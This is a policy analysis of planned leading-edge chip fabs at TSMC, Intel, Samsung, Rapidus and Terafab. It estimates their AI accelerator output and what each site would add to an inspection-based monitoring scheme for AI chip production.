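At a rally in October, Donald Trump said that the United States would soon make 50% of the world's chips, but TSMC has published no plan that would achieve this. Even having 30% of TSMC's most advanced capacity outside Taiwan would be enough to change a monitoring scheme, because inspectors confined to Taiwan would fall far short of 95% coverage.

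### Kumamoto

TSMC originally intended its second Kumamoto fab for roughly 7 nm chips. In January 2026 it left the choice of process open, but by April it had settled on N3, with volume production planned for 2028. Tom's Hardware described construction as stalled earlier this year, but in October Wei told analysts that the project was progressing smoothly, and TSMC kept the 2028 date.

The fab will be able to make accelerator dies, since Rubin and several of its rivals use N3, but TSMC has not said which products it will make there. TSMC also uses N3 to make phone processors, car chips and the base dies of HBM stacks, and Tom's Hardware attributes the change of process partly to demand from Japanese chip designers.

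The evidence leans towards the new Kumamoto fab doing at least some AI work. When an analyst asked in April what was driving demand for N3, Wei said it was still high-performance computing and AI. With N3 in short supply, TSMC would have little reason to keep accelerators out of a new fab that could make them. TSMC could also use Kumamoto to increase AI chip production indirectly, by moving phone chips there and using the freed capacity in Tainan for AI.

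A broad definition of AI chip plants would put Kumamoto on the list of declared sites as soon as its N3 lines start up. TSMC could leave the plant off under a narrow definition, but inspectors would then need a way to confirm that it had not switched to making AI chips.

### The US–Taiwan investment agreement

In January 2026, the United States and Taiwan signed a memorandum of understanding through their representative offices, the American Institute in Taiwan and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office, because they have no formal diplomatic relations. Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production, and Taiwan's government would provide at least $250 billion in credit guarantees to support further investment. In return, the United States would limit its general tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15% and give chipmakers that build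 in America a duty-free allowance.

A company building a new American plant can import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying the special tariff on chips. Once the plant is finished, the multiple falls to 1.5. A fab planned for 40,000 wafers a month would earn an allowance of 100,000 during construction and 60,000 afterwards. A company that wants to keep the larger allowance has a reason to start another fab when it completes one.

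US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the $250 billion included $100 billion that TSMC had pledged in 2025. TSMC had also begun its first three Arizona fabs before the two sides signed anything, so the agreement is not responsible for the whole campus.

The agreement also does not oblige TSMC to build. The company did not sign it, and Taiwan's government owns only about 6% of its shares. The government can offer guarantees and apply political pressure, but the companies still make the investment decisions. Wei refused to give a firm schedule in July, which suggests that TSMC believes it has that freedom.

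Tariffs are Washington's main means of enforcement. If Taiwanese companies invested too little, it could withdraw their allowance or raise the duty. But the chip duty that Trump imposed in January 2026 applied only to a narrow group of advanced chips and exempted those bound for American data centres, which weakens the threat. The two sides signed a fuller trade agreement in February, subject to approval by Taiwan's legislature, but the agreement cannot guarantee that a private company will find a particular fab worth completing.

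TSMC's contract for its CHIPS Act grant is narrower and firmer. The US government will pay up to $6.6 billion for the first three Arizona fabs as TSMC reaches agreed milestones. TSMC could still stop and give up the remaining money. Finished buildings and installed equipment are therefore a much better basis for forecasting the number of sites than the $250 billion.

### How TSMC copies a process

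TSMC first develops a process in Taiwan, where researchers and production engineers write a recipe for every step. The recipe specifies the machine, the materials, settings such as temperature and time, and the measurements a wafer must pass. For a new fab, TSMC buys matching machines and adjusts each until its test wafer results agree with the original fab's. Engineers then run complete wafers, compare their defects and electrical properties with the original fab's, and correct the differences. Customers check the chips before accepting regular deliveries. Nvidia can therefore move production of a Blackwell die from Tainan to Phoenix without the redesign a switch to Samsung would require.

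TSMC uses two programmes to manage this. According to Tom's Hardware, the Super Manufacturing Platform gives its large fabs common recipes, tool settings and yield controls, so that engineers can apply a fix at several fabs at once. Intel has long used a similar method called "Copy Exactly". TSMC's second programme, One Team, brings research and factory staff together, and TSMC says the programme made technology transfer 20% faster for N2 than for N3. TSMC has disclosed few details of either programme, and some of this description is Tom's Hardware's inference.

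The benefit is greatest for large dies. In the earlier yield example, 45% of accelerator dies had no defects on a mature process and 9% on an immature one. A copied fab that started with 0.12 defects per square centimetre, slightly above the mature figure of 0.1, would get 38% of its dies without defects. These defect rates are illustrative, but Wei said in January that defect density in Arizona was almost equal to that in Taiwan. He was describing N4, which TSMC had run in Taiwan for years before starting it in Phoenix. A node that is still improving would be harder to copy.

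Copying still requires buildings, permits, machines and trained staff. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and took about four and a half years to reach volume production. N3 production will start in Arizona almost five years after it started in Taiwan. For N2, the gap could be less than three years if the third Arizona fab starts in 2028. TSMC can therefore add sites faster than a new company could, but a new overseas campus still takes years, which would give inspectors time to prepare.

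### What TSMC's expansion adds to a declaration

Counting the plants in the table shows roughly how TSMC's part of a declaration would grow. The count treats Kumamoto as an AI site and Taiwan as a host state, and assumes that TSMC keeps to its schedule.

| | Late 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Declarants | 1 | 1 |
| Host states | 2 | 3 |
| Sites | 4 | 6 |
| Fab phases | Up to 14 | 19–21 |

The lower figure for 2028 leaves out the third Arizona fab and the fourth Kaohsiung phase, which have no firm dates. A Texas campus would probably come later.

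The number of buildings is growing fastest in absolute terms, but each one adds little work for inspectors who are already on the campus. A new campus needs its own inspection team and a new study of how wafers enter and leave. A new host state has to consent to inspections, give inspectors legal protection and agree on how they will handle trade secrets. Of TSMC's planned additions, Kumamoto would therefore increase the inspection burden most, though Japan has long accepted nuclear inspections and is unlikely to be a difficult case.

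Because one company runs all the sites, inspectors have only one company's processes to learn. They can also compare yields between fabs. If one fab reported a 50% yield for a die that another made at 65% on the same process, TSMC would have to explain the difference. This makes it harder to hide accelerators by understating yield at a single fab. Inspectors would still need to check some results themselves, because the comparison would not reveal whether TSMC had understated yield by the same amount at every fab.

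To preserve this advantage, the agreement would have to specify who must declare. TSMC runs the Kumamoto fabs through a subsidiary it owns jointly with Sony, Denso and Toyota, and it has a separate subsidiary in Arizona. If each legal owner had to report, the expansion would add declarants without adding a new manufacturer. It would be simpler to place the duty on the company that operates the fab. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms it is considering Terafab chipmaking expansion with Elon Musk* suggests that Terafab might own its Texas complex while TSMC leased part of it and ran its own production lines. Two operators could then share one address, and each would need its own entry on the list.

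## Intel and Samsung as alternative makers of AI chips

Intel and Samsung, the only other companies with leading-edge logic fabs that use EUV machines, are the most likely to join TSMC on the list of declarants. Neither makes the main dies for Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin, Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. Their new plants in the United States could make such chips, and customers that can't get enough wafers from TSMC are now considering both companies.

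The table shows where their relevant plants stood in November 2026.

| Site | Process | Status | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, Arizona: Fab 52 | 18A | In production | Achieved: since late 2025 |
| Intel, Arizona: Fab 62 | 18A, 18A-P | Installing equipment | Planned: by end of 2028 |
| Intel, Oregon | 18A, partly converting to Intel 3 | In production | Achieved for 18A; extra Intel 3 planned for second half of 2027 |
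| Intel, Ohio | Not settled | Under construction | First planned for 2025, now 2030–31 |
| Samsung, South Korea | 4 nm, 2 nm | In production | Achieved: 2 nm since 2025 |
| Samsung, Taylor: first fab | 2 nm | Installing equipment, trial run due in December | Planned: 2027 |
| Samsung, Taylor: second fab | 1.4 nm | Announced | Completion planned by 2030 |

### Intel's 18A, 18A-P and 14A

18A is Intel's most advanced process in production. La Opinión's *Intel consigue su primer cliente externo para fabricar chips* describes its two main features. RibbonFET transistors have a gate that completely surrounds the channel, which gives better control over the current. PowerVia supplies electricity through the back of the chip, leaving the front free for signal wires. TSMC uses the same kind of transistor in N2 and a similar way of supplying power in A16.

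Intel told visitors in October 2025 that it was increasing 18A production in Arizona and Oregon, according to RCR Wireless News' *Research note* (2025). Intel uses 18A for its own processors, including the Panther Lake laptop chip and the Clearwater Forest server chip.

18A-P is an improved version of Intel's 18A process and is compatible with designs made for 18A. Intel claims about 9% more performance at the same power, or 18% less power at the same performance. Intel began risk production on 18A-P in June 2026. The first Intel server processor on 18A-P, Diamond Rapids, should reach volume production in 2027, according to Hardwareluxx's *Das Datacenter-Geschäft als Retter* (2026).

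In October, Intel (2026) released version 0.9 of the process design kit for 14A, its next full node. The kit contains the rules and models that engineers need to lay out a chip. Intel's *Comments from CEO Lip-Bu Tan and CFO Dave Zinsner* (2026), from the July earnings call, puts risk production of Intel's own chips on 14A in the second half of 2027 and high-volume production in 2028. It is less clear where Intel will make them. Tom's Hardware expects Fab 62 to make 18A and its variants, and Intel has not yet decided how quickly to finish its Ohio site.

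In 2025 Intel warned that it might abandon its 14A manufacturing process if no large outside customer signed up. TechSpot's *Amazon, Apple, AMD, Google, Tesla, Microsoft, Nvidia, and Qualcomm* (2026) still treats that warning as current, but Intel committed in July to a full production ramp, partly for its own processors. 14A will therefore probably go into production even if no accelerator designer signs up.

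### What Intel's yield means for a large chip

Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in November that 18A yields had reached roughly 70%. He described the yields when he took over in March 2025 as "horrible", according to ABC Money's *Intel Lands First External Customer for Its 18A Chips* (2026). The 70% probably refers to Intel's laptop chips, which have far smaller dies than a typical accelerator.

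If 70% of 1 cm² dies have no defects, the yield formula used earlier implies that only about 6% of 8 cm² dies have none. Spare circuits would make many of the defective dies usable, but Intel would still get far fewer usable dies per wafer than TSMC gets on a mature node. A designer could avoid much of the problem by splitting the accelerator into smaller dies, as AMD does. At the same defect rate, about half of 2 cm² dies would have no defects.

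Intel's 18A output rose by more than 50% between the first and second quarters of 2026 and exceeded its target by about 25%. Intel gave no wafer count with these figures, so they can't be used to estimate how many accelerators it could make. According to TechSpot, the investment bank Piper Sandler puts the cost of equipment for a 14A fab with 20,000 wafer starts a month at about $10 billion. TSMC's N2 capacity should be more than four times that fab's capacity by the end of 2026.

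### The unnamed customer and the Maia reports

On 18 November 2026, Tan told a conference in Austin that Intel had "just signed the first customer" for 18A. Intel's technology chief, Pushkar Ranade, later said the customer had chosen 18A-P. Intel did not disclose the customer's name, the contract value, the volume or a production date, and ABC Money found no press release or regulatory filing supporting the claim.

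Intel has not explained why it calls this customer its first. The Japanese chip designer Socionext had already said in August that it would develop chips on 18A-P (Stan, 2026, *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*). The new contract may be larger or further along than Socionext's.

In October 2025 the trade press claimed that Intel would make Microsoft's Maia 2 accelerator on 18A or 18A-P, and Intel neither confirmed nor denied it. Microsoft launched its Maia 200 accelerator in January 2026 on TSMC's N3, so an Intel-made Maia would have to be a variant or a later chip. On the day of Tan's remark, Intel named Microsoft as a customer for EMIB, its advanced packaging method, which companies can buy without ordering any Intel wafers.

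Most of the other speculation concerns chips other than AI accelerators. Reports have linked Apple to Intel's 18A-P process for Mac processors, but neither company has confirmed this. According to Mint, Bajarin told CNBC that Amazon, Microsoft and Google were struggling to get enough TSMC capacity for their own server processors and would have reason to take some of that work elsewhere. If the customer wants Mac or server processors, Intel will have won an important foundry order without becoming a maker of frontier AI chips.

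Interest in 14A is broader but weaker. Piper Sandler says that Amazon, Apple, AMD, Google, Tesla, Microsoft, Nvidia and Qualcomm are evaluating the process. Evaluating a process means studying its design kit and perhaps running test chips, and none of the eight has announced an order. In April, Intel said it expected the first design commitments between the second half of 2026 and the first half of 2027 (*1Q2026 Earnings Call*, 2026). By July, the company still had not signed a large customer for its wafers, according to NDTV Profit's *Intel's Rosy Results Still Leave Questions About Customers*.

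Outside customers provided $293 million, or about 5%, of Intel Foundry's $5.8 billion revenue in the second quarter, and Intel's own product divisions provided nearly all the rest. Intel says that its "AI-driven businesses" provide about 70% of company revenue, but these businesses mostly sell general-purpose processors for PCs and servers. AI data centres need many server processors to feed data to accelerators and run software for AI agents, but these processors do little of the arithmetic in training a large model, so a count of AI computing power should leave them out. TSMC made Gaudi 3, Intel's main accelerator of recent years.

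### Cancelled fabs, then a shortage

Intel's recent history shows how quickly a list of planned sites can become wrong. In 2022 it announced large new fabs in Ohio and in Magdeburg, Germany. After losses and weak demand, Intel cancelled the Magdeburg fabs and a packaging plant in Poland in July 2025, and slowed the Ohio project. Tan told staff at the time that Intel had invested too much, too soon. James (2026), in *Intel's fab roadmap examined*, counts cancelled projects in three countries.

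By January 2026, Intel was short of capacity, and it said that supply constraints had significantly limited its sales. It began the year planning to cut capital spending, but in July it raised its budget to more than $20 billion and forecast a much larger budget for 2027. Its firm orders for chipmaking equipment rose by nearly 40% in the third quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel shifts production capacity from consumer to server CPUs* (2026). Intel is now installing equipment in Fab 62 ahead of schedule and studying whether it can speed up work at its Ohio site, where it put up the first large steel truss in October.

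The expansion only partly returns to the old plan. PC sales have fallen while demand for server processors has jumped, so Intel is converting some Oregon capacity from 18A to the older Intel 3, which it uses to make its current Xeon server chips. It is also expanding Intel 3 production in Ireland. 18A capacity will therefore grow in Arizona but shrink in Oregon. Ohio could end up making memory. DonanımHaber's *Intel hisseleri çakıldı, zayıf PC pazarı beklentileri vurdu* (2026) relays September reports that SK Hynix might lease production space there.

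Accidents can limit supply even when chipmakers add capacity. IBTimes UK's *Intel Stock Sinks Over 20% as Chipmaker Warns PC Slowdown Will Persist* (2026) reports that an explosion at Intel's Israeli fab in October killed two workers and forced a long shutdown, which Intel expects to reduce its revenue by about $600 million over two quarters. The fab makes older chips, so the accident does not directly affect AI accelerators, but it adds to the pressure on Intel's own products.

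Unfinished buildings matter more to a monitoring scheme than announcements do, because Intel can equip an existing shell such as Fab 62 much sooner than it could build a new campus. If companies had to declare completed cleanrooms as well as operating fabs, inspectors would know where capacity could appear within two or three years.

### Samsung's Korean lines

Samsung runs its foundry business from Pyeongtaek, Hwaseong and Giheung in South Korea, and its new American site is in Taylor. It began mass production on its first 2 nm process, SF2, in 2025. The first product was the Exynos 2600, a phone processor that Samsung designed itself. An improved version of the process, SF2P, follows in 2026, and Taylor will use a further version, SF2P+.

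CNews' *Американская фабрика Samsung начинает выпуск 2 нм чипов* (2026), relaying Reuters, reports that Samsung's older 4 nm line at Pyeongtaek has run at full capacity since late 2025 and that the company has raised some prices by 10–15%. Samsung uses the 4 nm process for customers' processors and for the logic die at the bottom of each of its HBM4 stacks.

Samsung's 2 nm yield is harder to establish. In April, Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined* (2026) put it near 55%, too low for profitable volume production. Asianet Newsable's *Samsung's $37B Texas chip plant installs machines for Tesla production* gives 50–60%, against 80–90% for TSMC. By September, according to CNews, technology media were reporting about 80%. Samsung has published none of these figures. Yield on a young process could rise that much in five months, but the 80% figure needs confirmation from a customer.

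The difference would matter to an accelerator designer. If the yields refer to phone chips of about 1 cm², then by the simple formula, less than 1% of 8 cm² dies would have no defects at a 55% yield, and about 17% would have none at an 80% yield.

Samsung has tried to compensate with lower prices. It reportedly charges around $20,000 for a 2 nm wafer, a third less than TSMC. For small dies, that discount roughly offsets Samsung's lower yield of 55%, compared with TSMC's reported 80–90%. TSMC would still be cheaper for large dies at those yields. If Samsung's yield reached 80%, its dies would be clearly cheaper than TSMC's.

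### Taylor and Tesla's chips

Samsung broke ground at Taylor in late 2022, then let construction stall through 2024 and into 2025 because it had no committed customers and its process had poor yields. The US government cut the planned grant from up to $6.4 billion to up to $4.745 billion as Samsung reduced the project's scope. The outlook changed in July 2025, when Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract running through 2033. In April 2026, Samsung started moving equipment into the plant.

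Samsung's plant in Taylor, Texas, has a planned capacity of about 50,000 wafers a month. In September, CNews expected trial production to start at the end of that month or in early October, ahead of the original plan. In November, Free Press Journal's *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December* (2026) put the start a couple of months later. Mass production is still due in 2027, so the plant has no volume output yet.

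Tesla plans to have several chips made there. Samsung and TSMC will each make a version of AI5. Samsung completed the design of its version in July, according to a Samsung engineer's post, later deleted, that was reported in *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* (Nam, 2026). The $16.5 billion contract covers AI6. Asianet Newsable says Samsung will make AI6 alone, but SemiAnalysis names both Samsung and TSMC. A delayed test run has reportedly pushed volume production of AI6 back by about six months, towards late 2027. An upgraded version of the current AI4 car chip is due around mid-2027.

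These orders are binding, at least for AI6, but they do not clearly count as orders for frontier AI chips. Tesla designed AI5 and AI6 to run its self-driving software and its Optimus robot, and a chip that steers a car adds nothing to the computing power available for training the most capable models. Yet Musk has said that AI5 will go first to robots and to Tesla's AI data centres. The same die could end up in a robot or a data centre, and Samsung would not necessarily know which when it shipped the wafer. A production declaration would have to cover such chips, and later tracking would have to separate those in robots from those in data centres.

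At the reported price of $20,000 per wafer, Tesla's $16.5 billion order would buy about 825,000 wafers. Spread over 2027 to 2033, that is nearly 10,000 a month, or about a fifth of Taylor's planned capacity. Musk has called the $16.5 billion a minimum, so the actual volume could be several times higher.

CNews reports that Broadcom and Arm have also placed orders at Taylor. Broadcom helps design accelerators for other companies, so its order would be significant if it is for an accelerator, but neither the product nor the volume is public. Samsung plans to start building a second Taylor fab before the end of 2026 and to complete it by 2030.

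### Groq's processors and other AI orders

Samsung's closest current link to frontier AI is Groq, an American company that designs processors for running language models quickly. Groq chose Samsung's 4 nm process in 2023, and Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in late 2025. On TSMC's April earnings call, analysts mentioned Groq's processor and Tesla's chips as signs of growing competition from Samsung, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (2026). TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, replied that TSMC was already working with the customer on the next generation.

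Groq's chips hold a model's data in memory on the logic die and do not need HBM. A definition of accelerator based on HBM would therefore exclude them, even though data centres use them to run large models. Scher and colleagues suggested that inspectors could recognise AI chips partly by their HBM capacity. Inspectors using that test would miss Groq's chips, and they could not work out how many Samsung had made by counting HBM stacks. An agreement would need to define AI chips by their computing performance too.

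Samsung's one confirmed 2 nm customer for conventional AI accelerators is Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company that has ordered both the logic and the packaging from Samsung. The order shows that Samsung can win this kind of work, but Preferred Networks is unlikely to buy chips on the scale of Google or Nvidia's customers.

The orders and reports differ widely in how much they commit anyone to:

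| Customer | Foundry and process | Product | State of the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed company | Intel, 18A-P | Unknown | Signed, according to Tan |
| Socionext | Intel, 18A-P | New chips, not specified | Customer has announced it |
| Microsoft | Intel, 18A or 18A-P | Maia accelerator | Unconfirmed report |
| Apple | Intel, 18A-P | Mac processors | Unconfirmed report |
| Eight large US companies | Intel, 14A | Unknown | Reported evaluations |
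| Tesla | Samsung, 2 nm | AI5 and AI6 | AI6 contract signed, AI5 design complete |
| Preferred Networks | Samsung, 2 nm | AI accelerator | Confirmed, volume undisclosed |
| Groq | Samsung, 4 nm | Processor for running models | Groq chose Samsung in 2023 |
| Broadcom and Arm | Samsung, 2 nm | Unknown | Press reports |
| AMD | Samsung, 2 nm | Processor | Unconfirmed report |
| Qualcomm | Samsung, 2 nm | Phone processors | Reported talks |

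### How much AI computing power they could supply

Neither Intel nor Samsung publishes a forecast of its share of AI computing power, but a rough calculation gives a range. TSMC's plans for Tainan and its N2 fabs imply about 420,000 wafers a month on N3, N2 and A16 by the end of 2028. If accelerators take two-fifths of that, TSMC will process about 170,000 accelerator wafers a month. The calculation assumes this will rise to 300,000 by the end of 2030.

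In the modest case, Samsung uses a small part of Taylor's capacity for data-centre chips, and Intel makes no accelerators until after 2028. In the strong case, Samsung devotes most of Taylor's first fab to accelerators by 2030, while Intel fills a fab of the size Piper Sandler describes. In both cases, each Samsung or Intel wafer provides 70% as much computing power as a TSMC wafer in 2028 and 85% in 2030, to allow for lower yields.

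| | 2028, modest | 2028, strong | 2030, modest | 2030, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC accelerator wafers per month | 170,000 | 170,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Samsung accelerator wafers per month | 5,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Intel accelerator wafers per month | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| **Samsung's share of computing power** | **2%** | **7%** | **3%** | **10%** |
| **Intel's share of computing power** | **0%** | **2%** | **1%** | **5%** |

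These are shares of the three companies' combined output, so any production in China or by new entrants would lower them a little. The wafer numbers for Samsung and Intel are assumptions, and a single large order could change them. Even in the strong case, TSMC has about 85% in 2030.

The modest case is more likely for 2028. A designer wanting large volumes that year would need a nearly finished design now, and there is no publicly known order of this kind for a frontier chip at either company. The outcome for 2030 is much less certain because customers still have time to choose Intel's 14A or a later Samsung process.

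### Whether they become lasting second sources

Intel and Samsung could win AI chip orders because customers that need more wafers than TSMC can supply before 2029 have few other options. Once a customer has paid to adapt its design blocks to either company's process, its next chip there will cost less. American buyers also want more production outside Taiwan.

There are good reasons to expect both companies to remain in leading-edge foundry work through 2030, since both can survive losses that would ruin a start-up. Samsung's memory business is making record profits and has covered the foundry's large losses. Tesla's contract also gives Samsung's Taylor fab an anchor customer until 2033. Intel Foundry lost $1.9 billion in the third quarter, but Intel's own processors keep its fabs busy, and the parent company raised $23 billion by selling shares. The US government owns a stake in Intel,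 which makes it less likely to let the company fail.

Intel and Samsung may still win few accelerator orders. TSMC already makes nearly all accelerator logic, and its customers know how its processes behave with very large dies. Samsung has postponed its 1.4 nm process from 2027 to 2029, a year after TSMC plans to begin volume production on A14. Node names don't compare exactly between companies, but Samsung will still be refining its 2 nm family while TSMC's customers move to A14.

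The shortage that attracts outside customers to Intel has also left it without enough wafers for its own server processors, and Tan calls increasing Xeon supply the immediate priority. Intel expects supply to be especially tight in the first half of 2027, with substrates, the boards that connect its dies, in short supply as well. A customer would have to trust Intel to reserve capacity for a competitor's chip when Intel could sell more of its own.

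Designers could instead divide their orders by type of chip, keeping accelerators at TSMC and sending server, car and phone processors to Intel and Samsung, whose lower yields matter less for those chips. If Apple moved some Mac chips to Intel, for instance, TSMC would have more capacity for Nvidia's chips. Intel's foundry business could then grow while accelerator production stayed as concentrated or became more so.

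That division of work seems likely to last through 2028, though Samsung and Intel could get more accelerator orders towards 2030. Some large designers will probably have one of them make at least one real product, if only to gain bargaining power with TSMC. They have less reason to move the chip that brings in most of their revenue.

### What their plants would add to a declaration

Under a narrow definition that covers only accelerators with HBM, Samsung would have to declare a logic fab once it made Preferred Networks' chip in volume. Intel might not have to declare one before 2028. A broad definition that covers plants able to make AI chips would immediately include sites at both companies, among them Intel's Arizona and Oregon campuses and Samsung's leading-edge lines in Korea.

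Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas, and Intel's American fabs would not add another country to inspect, and South Korea would have to admit inspectors to its HBM factories anyway. Most of the extra work would come from two more companies declaring their logic chip production.

Even in the strong case for 2030, inspectors could reach 95% coverage without Intel if they covered Samsung's Taylor site and every TSMC campus that makes accelerators, but the margin is too thin to rely on. A buyer that wanted to avoid monitoring would also seek out any foundry left off the inspection list, so the agreement should cover Intel and Samsung as soon as they start making accelerators, however small their share.

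## Rapidus and Terafab as new entrants

Intel and Samsung already run leading-edge fabs, but Rapidus and Terafab are trying to enter the business with no manufacturing record. Rapidus is a Japanese company with heavy state backing. Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla are building Terafab in Texas. Neither Rapidus nor Terafab had begun commercial production by early December 2026.

| Project | Step | Date | Status |
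|---|---|---|---|
| Rapidus | Ground-breaking in Chitose, Hokkaido | September 2023 | Achieved |
| Rapidus | Pilot line, then first 2 nm transistors | April and July 2025 | Achieved |
| Rapidus | Working memory circuits | Summer 2026 | Reportedly missed |
| Rapidus | Standard 2 nm chips | October 2027 to March 2028 | Planned, small volumes |
| Rapidus | High-performance 2 nm chips for AI | Year to March 2029, or later | Delayed |
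| Terafab | Research fab in Austin | Begun April 2026 | Under construction |
| Terafab | First phase in Grimes County | Begun August to October 2026 | Under construction |
| Terafab | Test chips | 2027 | Announced |
| Terafab | Volume production | 2028 | Announced |

### Reproducing IBM's process in Hokkaido

A group of large Japanese companies, including Toyota and Sony, set up Rapidus in 2022. It had no process of its own, so it licensed 2 nm technology from IBM, which had given up its fabs in 2015 but kept a research centre in Albany, New York. Rapidus sent engineers to Albany to learn the process, according to a summary of the company's plan by Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI, *Rapidus株式会社の実施計画の概要*). Engineers then worked around the clock in Chitose to reproduce it, DIGITIMES (2025) reported.

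Licensing IBM's 2 nm process saved Rapidus years of research, but this helps less than copying an existing fab, as TSMC does. IBM never ran the process in a commercial fab, so Rapidus has no working production line to check its wafers against.

Rapidus's early work went quickly. In July 2025, 22 months after breaking ground, Rapidus (2025) announced that it had begun measuring the electrical behaviour of its first 2 nm transistors. The next step was to make SRAM, the fast memory inside a processor, whose repeated cells reveal defects that testing single transistors would miss.

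Bloomberg's sources say that Rapidus missed its target of showing working SRAM by summer 2026 and is also struggling with particles in its cleanroom. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (2026), which relays the claims, notes that they leave open whether single cells are failing or only larger arrays. TSMC had working SRAM on N2 much earlier relative to production, with yields above 50% on a 256-megabit test chip in April 2023, two and a half years before volume production. If Bloomberg's sources are right, Rapidus has at most 16 months to go from no working SRAM to saleable chips.

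### Processing one wafer at a time

An ordinary fab treats dozens of wafers together at several steps, such as cleaning and etching with acid. Rapidus plans to treat every wafer individually at every step. This requires more complex and expensive equipment and makes processing slower, according to Shilov's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits*. In return, engineers get data on each wafer and can adjust the settings before the next one, which should help them raise yield with fewer wafers. As a small producer, Rapidus needs an advantage like this because TSMC has far more wafers to learn from.

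The method also suits small orders. Rapidus can switch between products more often than TSMC, according to heise online's *Chip manufacturer Rapidus presents its first 2-nanometer wafer*, and it wants customers who need custom chips in modest numbers. Each wafer would have a detailed processing history, which would help inspectors because it is harder to falsify than a monthly total. But a fab that makes many designs in small batches has many different yields, and inspectors would have little past production to show what is normal for each design.

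### The delay to AI chips

According to CNA's *Japan's Rapidus delays production start for some cutting-edge chips*, Rapidus said on 3 December 2026 that it would still start producing some chips in the financial year ending March 2028, but would delay others until the following year or later. The delay affects the chips that matter most for AI. UDN's *追趕台積電遇瓶頸 Rapidus高效能AI晶片量產傳延至2028年*, citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, reports that Rapidus will give customers a standard design kit for car and robot chips in early 2027, and one for high-performance AI chips only around 2028.

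A designer cannot finish an accelerator without Rapidus's process design kit, and after receiving it still needs time to lay out the chip and test samples. Rapidus's Chitose fab therefore seems unlikely to produce large numbers of accelerators before 2030.

Rapidus blames the delay on customers who now want more demanding chips. That may be true, but if Bloomberg's account of the SRAM is right, the company would have struggled to keep its original schedule anyway. Even the schedule for the standard chips is in doubt. Chipmakers usually begin risk production about a year before volume production, so Rapidus would have to start risk production by about March 2027.

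### Public money and missing customers

Japan's government had committed about ¥2.6 trillion to Rapidus by June 2026, with ¥2.354 trillion in research support (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan approves additional $4 bln for chipmaker Rapidus*, 2026) and ¥250 billion in shares (Argus Media, *Japan adds funding for Rapidus semiconductor project*, 2026). METI is considering another ¥450 billion (Jiji Press, *Industry Ministry to Invest Additional 150 B. Yen in Rapidus*, 2026). It may also guarantee ¥550 billion in loans (ANSA, *Giappone, Rapidus rinvia la produzione di massa dei chip AI al 2028*, 2026).

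Private investors have been slower. Rapidus wants them to put in about ¥1 trillion, but 32 companies and other investors had provided ¥167.6 billion by February. The whole plan, including later nodes, will cost more than ¥7 trillion (about $44 billion), while TSMC has budgeted at least $60 billion for 2026 alone.

The larger gap is the lack of customers. Rapidus was in talks with more than 60 companies in early 2026 and had given about ten of them initial price quotes (TrendForce's *Rapidus Reportedly Secures ¥167.6B Private Funding* (2026)). Its chief executive, Atsuyoshi Koike, expected customers to make announcements in the second half of the year. In July, *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) still found no committed volume customer. In October the company named 17 partners, which will help customers design chips but have not ordered any. The most likely customers named so far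 are Fujitsu and IBM Japan, which are developing AI chips with METI's support. TrendForce cites a Japanese report that both may use Rapidus as their foundry.

Khaleej Times' *Japan's $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers* (2026) reports that an executive at one potential customer told Reuters the company is hesitant because it already uses TSMC and fears it could not return to TSMC if Rapidus failed. But an analyst at the research firm Omdia thinks many smaller buyers cannot get capacity from TSMC. Rapidus itself estimates that 2 nm supply will fall 10–30% short of demand in 2030, though it made that estimate in 2025, before TSMC's latest expansion plans.

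Rapidus could survive a slow start because the state has invested so much in it. The government holds a golden share, which lets it veto decisions such as dissolving the company. In a serious crisis, it could also convert its non-voting shares into voting shares, which should give it at least two-thirds of the votes or as close to that as possible. The fab could therefore stay open for years with few customers, and it would remain on the list of declared sites.

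### Who would declare the Chitose plant

State ownership also complicates who must declare. TrendForce reported that, as of late 2025, the government research agency NEDO owned the factory and its equipment and leased them to Rapidus. If the agreement placed the duty on owners, an agency that makes no chips would have to file the declaration. Requiring the operator to declare would avoid this, and the same rule is needed for TSMC's joint venture in Kumamoto.

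Rapidus has its packaging line at Seiko Epson's plant in Chitose. There it has made a prototype interposer, the layer that connects dies within a package, on a 600 mm square panel (Rapidus, 2026). Production there or elsewhere in Chitose should start in the year to March 2029. If Rapidus packages accelerators at Seiko Epson's plant, the plant would probably count as a second site.

Press reports describe a second Hokkaido fab for 1.4 nm chips around 2029, but Rapidus has not announced it as a firm project. According to METI's summary, 1.4 nm and 1 nm production would follow 2 nm at intervals of two to three years. The first fab is already late on AI chips, so 2029 looks very early for the second. The lawmaker who leads the ruling party's group on chip strategy has also mentioned possible manufacturing in the United States.

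### Terafab's announcements and Intel's role

In March 2026, Musk announced Terafab, a plant that would make logic dies and memory and package them under one roof. He argued that his companies would soon need more chips than any supplier could sell them. Intel joined on 7 April, saying in a post on X that it would help to "refactor silicon fab technology" and contribute its ability to design, make and package chips. In the post, Intel did not name a process or explain how the work would be divided. If Terafab licensed an Intel process such as 14A, it could skip much of the research that Rapidus had to buy from IBM, and it could compare its results with those from Intel's production fabs.

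SpaceX broke ground in April on a research fab at Tesla's Gigafactory in Austin, according to Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026). In May it told officials in Grimes County, north-west of Houston, that it would invest $55 billion there and perhaps as much as $119 billion. The firm commitment is much smaller. On 6 August the governor of Texas announced a first phase worth $16.8 billion with 3,000 jobs (Kite, 2026, *Gov. Greg Abbott announces $16.8 billion SpaceX chip manufacturing plant in Texas*).

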